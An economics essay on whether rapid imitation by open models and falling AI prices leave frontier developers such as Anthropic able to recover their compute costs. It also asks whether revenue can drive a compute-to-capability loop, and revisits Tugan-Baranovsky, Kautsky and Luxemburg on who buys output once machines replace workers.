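The best case for the objection relies only on quick imitation, not on the labour theory of value. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* includes an estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the best closed models within a year, even when they ran on a single consumer graphics card. A developer that trains a better system would then have at most a year before customers could get the same ability for little more than the cost of electricity and a chip. Rivals with their own large models may catch up in only a few months.

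The developer has to recover its training costs in that time. If it sells the same quantity of a new ability every quarter, and the price falls by 66 per cent a quarter, the initial rate on Epoch's measure, revenue over the model's life comes to about one and a half times the first quarter's. If the quantity sold doubled every quarter, lifetime revenue would be about three times the first quarter's. The quantity would have to triple every quarter to keep quarterly revenue steady.

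Meanwhile each new round costs more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. An investor who has just recovered $10 billion might face a request for $40 billion. Much of the spending is fixed in advance. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* reports that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to compute and infrastructure, which it will owe even if the price of its models falls. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* says that customers have little reason to stay loyal, or even to buy now, if a better, cheaper model is only weeks or months away.

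Anthropic's results in the summer of 2026 suggest how much an AI company's sales depend on having better models than its rivals. Its revenue grew by about 140 per cent between the first and second quarters, but by only 47 per cent between the second and third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on his blog thezvi, attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, so the cause isn't certain.

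Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier developers' prices are also falling at every level of ability. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna undercut OpenAI's own earlier model. This is a good reason to expect the leading companies to keep their customers, but a weaker reason to expect them to profit from old abilities, since a company that matches an open model's price also has to accept its thin margin.

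A better answer is that a developer can renew its lead. If it stays six months ahead, it always has something nobody else sells, even though everything it sold a year ago is now cheap. Its profit depends on how many customers need the newest ability. The lead will be worth very little if most of them only want their emails summarised, but customers who want software written or drugs designed may pay well for a model that succeeds slightly more often.

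So far, Anthropic has recovered its costs better as prices have fallen. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* puts the company's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, so Anthropic earned 63 cents of revenue for each dollar of this spending. In the first half of 2026, it spent nearly $9 billion and earned about $1.80 per dollar. In the third quarter, the ratio slipped to about $1.70, using Epoch's estimate of nearly $10 billion. The spending totals include compute for developing future models, so customers in 2026 were paying for nearly all of Anthropic's operations and much of the work on successors. One company over a few quarters is a small sample, and Anthropic grew faster than almost any other company.

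If the lead became too short to repay the cost of large training runs, developers could train smaller models, or train large ones less often, rather than stop. If several slowed down, prices at the frontier would fall more slowly, and whoever built the next model would keep the lead for longer.

Competition can also make a developer build a better machine even when building lowers everyone's profits. Suppose two laboratories each earn $10 billion a year. If one builds a successor, it earns $15 billion and the other $2 billion. If both build, prices fall and each earns $5 billion. Each therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes its situation in much this way in its prospectus. Its core plan is to "close the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investment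 will stop, as Roberts predicts, only if developers expect to lose more by building than by falling behind.

### From revenue to compute to capability

Prices matter to recursive self-improvement mainly because revenue buys compute. A better model wins more customers, their payments buy more chips, and the chips train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues apply this loop to a single company as well as to the whole economy, and consider it self-evident that the loop is already operating at company level. In their model, the loop could produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to research.

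Their estimate that 1 per cent more training compute adds 0.065 ECI points gives a rough idea of how strong the loop would have to be. If a company's compute grows in proportion to its revenue, each extra point would have to raise revenue by about 15 per cent, the same threshold as for research. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Over roughly that period its models gained 16 points, so revenue grew by about 18 per cent a point, a little above the threshold. But its spending on compute and infrastructure only quadrupled, or grew by about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Both figures overstate the loop's strength, because they attribute all the growth to better models, including whatever came from new products and from investors' hopes.

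If rivals matched every improvement within weeks and prices collapsed, a better model would bring in extra revenue only briefly, and the loop in which revenue pays for more chips would lose nearly all its strength. Developers could still buy somewhat more computation each year as chips got cheaper, or with outside money. But acceleration that depended on revenue would fade, and any that remained would have to come from AI's help with research.

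In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the core loop of self-improvement doesn't depend on sales, because it needs no link to economic output. Prices that fall because models need less computing to run would help the loop, since a laboratory would get more AI labour from the same chips. A fall caused by thinner profit margins would bring no such benefit. AI work is a product to sell, but it is also one of the main things a developer needs to build better AI, which the objection leaves out.

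### Developers who do not need sales

A laboratory could keep its best model to itself and earn money by using it to, for instance, design drugs or trade shares. If a task costs $1,000 in human labour and about $30 in model time, as Redwood Research's estimate implies, the laboratory could pay for many failed attempts and for checking the results, and still spend less than it would on human labour. The price of model time elsewhere wouldn't matter to the laboratory unless rivals used equally cheap models to design the same drugs.

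Anthropic could also live on its investors' money for a while. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, and its share sale and a private placement in November raised about $105 billion more. That money would pay for nearly six years of compute with no customers if spending stayed at the third quarter's rate of roughly $40 billion a year, or about 19 months if spending kept quadrupling every year. Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Investors still expect to get their money back eventually, so this only postpones the need for profit.

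States don't have to make a profit. The United States, for example, paid for the Apollo programme out of taxes. A government that wanted better AI for its armed forces, or feared that another government would build it first, would judge a successor machine by what it could do. A fall in the machines' labour value would not change these reasons for building them, and lower prices would let the government buy more. It would still need chips, electricity and a tax base, and voters might prefer to spend the money on something else.

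### Who buys if wages vanish

An AI developer's customers need income too. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, but those businesses mostly sell to other firms and people, and wages pay for much of what households buy. If machines replaced all workers, it is unclear who would buy what these businesses sell.

At the start of the twentieth century, the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that investment can take the place of consumption. If owners spend their profits on new machines, the makers of machines have customers, and output can keep growing while workers' consumption shrinks. He imagined an extreme case in which machines had replaced every worker except one, who set all the machinery in motion. Even then, he thought capitalism could carry on undisturbed, provided that the different industries grew in the right proportions.

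His critics included other Marxists. Karl Kautsky replied that production has to serve human consumption in the end, however many machines come in between. Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), objected that machines whose only purpose is to make more machines give capitalists no reason to keep investing. She looked for the missing buyers in economies that capitalism had not yet absorbed.

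Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Workers earn 60 and spend it all, and owners earn 40, of which they consume 10 and invest 30. Machines then replace the workers, so owners receive all 100. The owners now have enough income to buy all the output, but it will all sell only if they spend that income. If they consume 20, they must invest the other 80. If they find only 50 worth investing, 30 units go unsold, and firms will cut production.

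Tugan-Baranovsky was right that such an economy is possible. The bread economy grows fastest when its owners use every machine to make more machines. Kautsky and Luxemburg better explained why it might break down, because investment on that scale depends on owners continuing to expect a use for what they build. If owners become pessimistic, demand for machines can disappear quickly, even though the machines still work perfectly.

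Investors in AI had a mild version of this worry in the autumn of 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in technology shares as investors began to doubt that trillions of dollars of data centres and chips would pay off soon enough. The Paypers mentions concern about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases. A few weeks later, investors still bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares, the largest stock market debut on record.

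People can also buy things with income from capital instead of wages, as shareholders and pensioners already do. In the example, a government could tax the owners 30 units and give the money to people who would spend it. The owners would still consume 20 and invest 50, and firms would sell everything they made.
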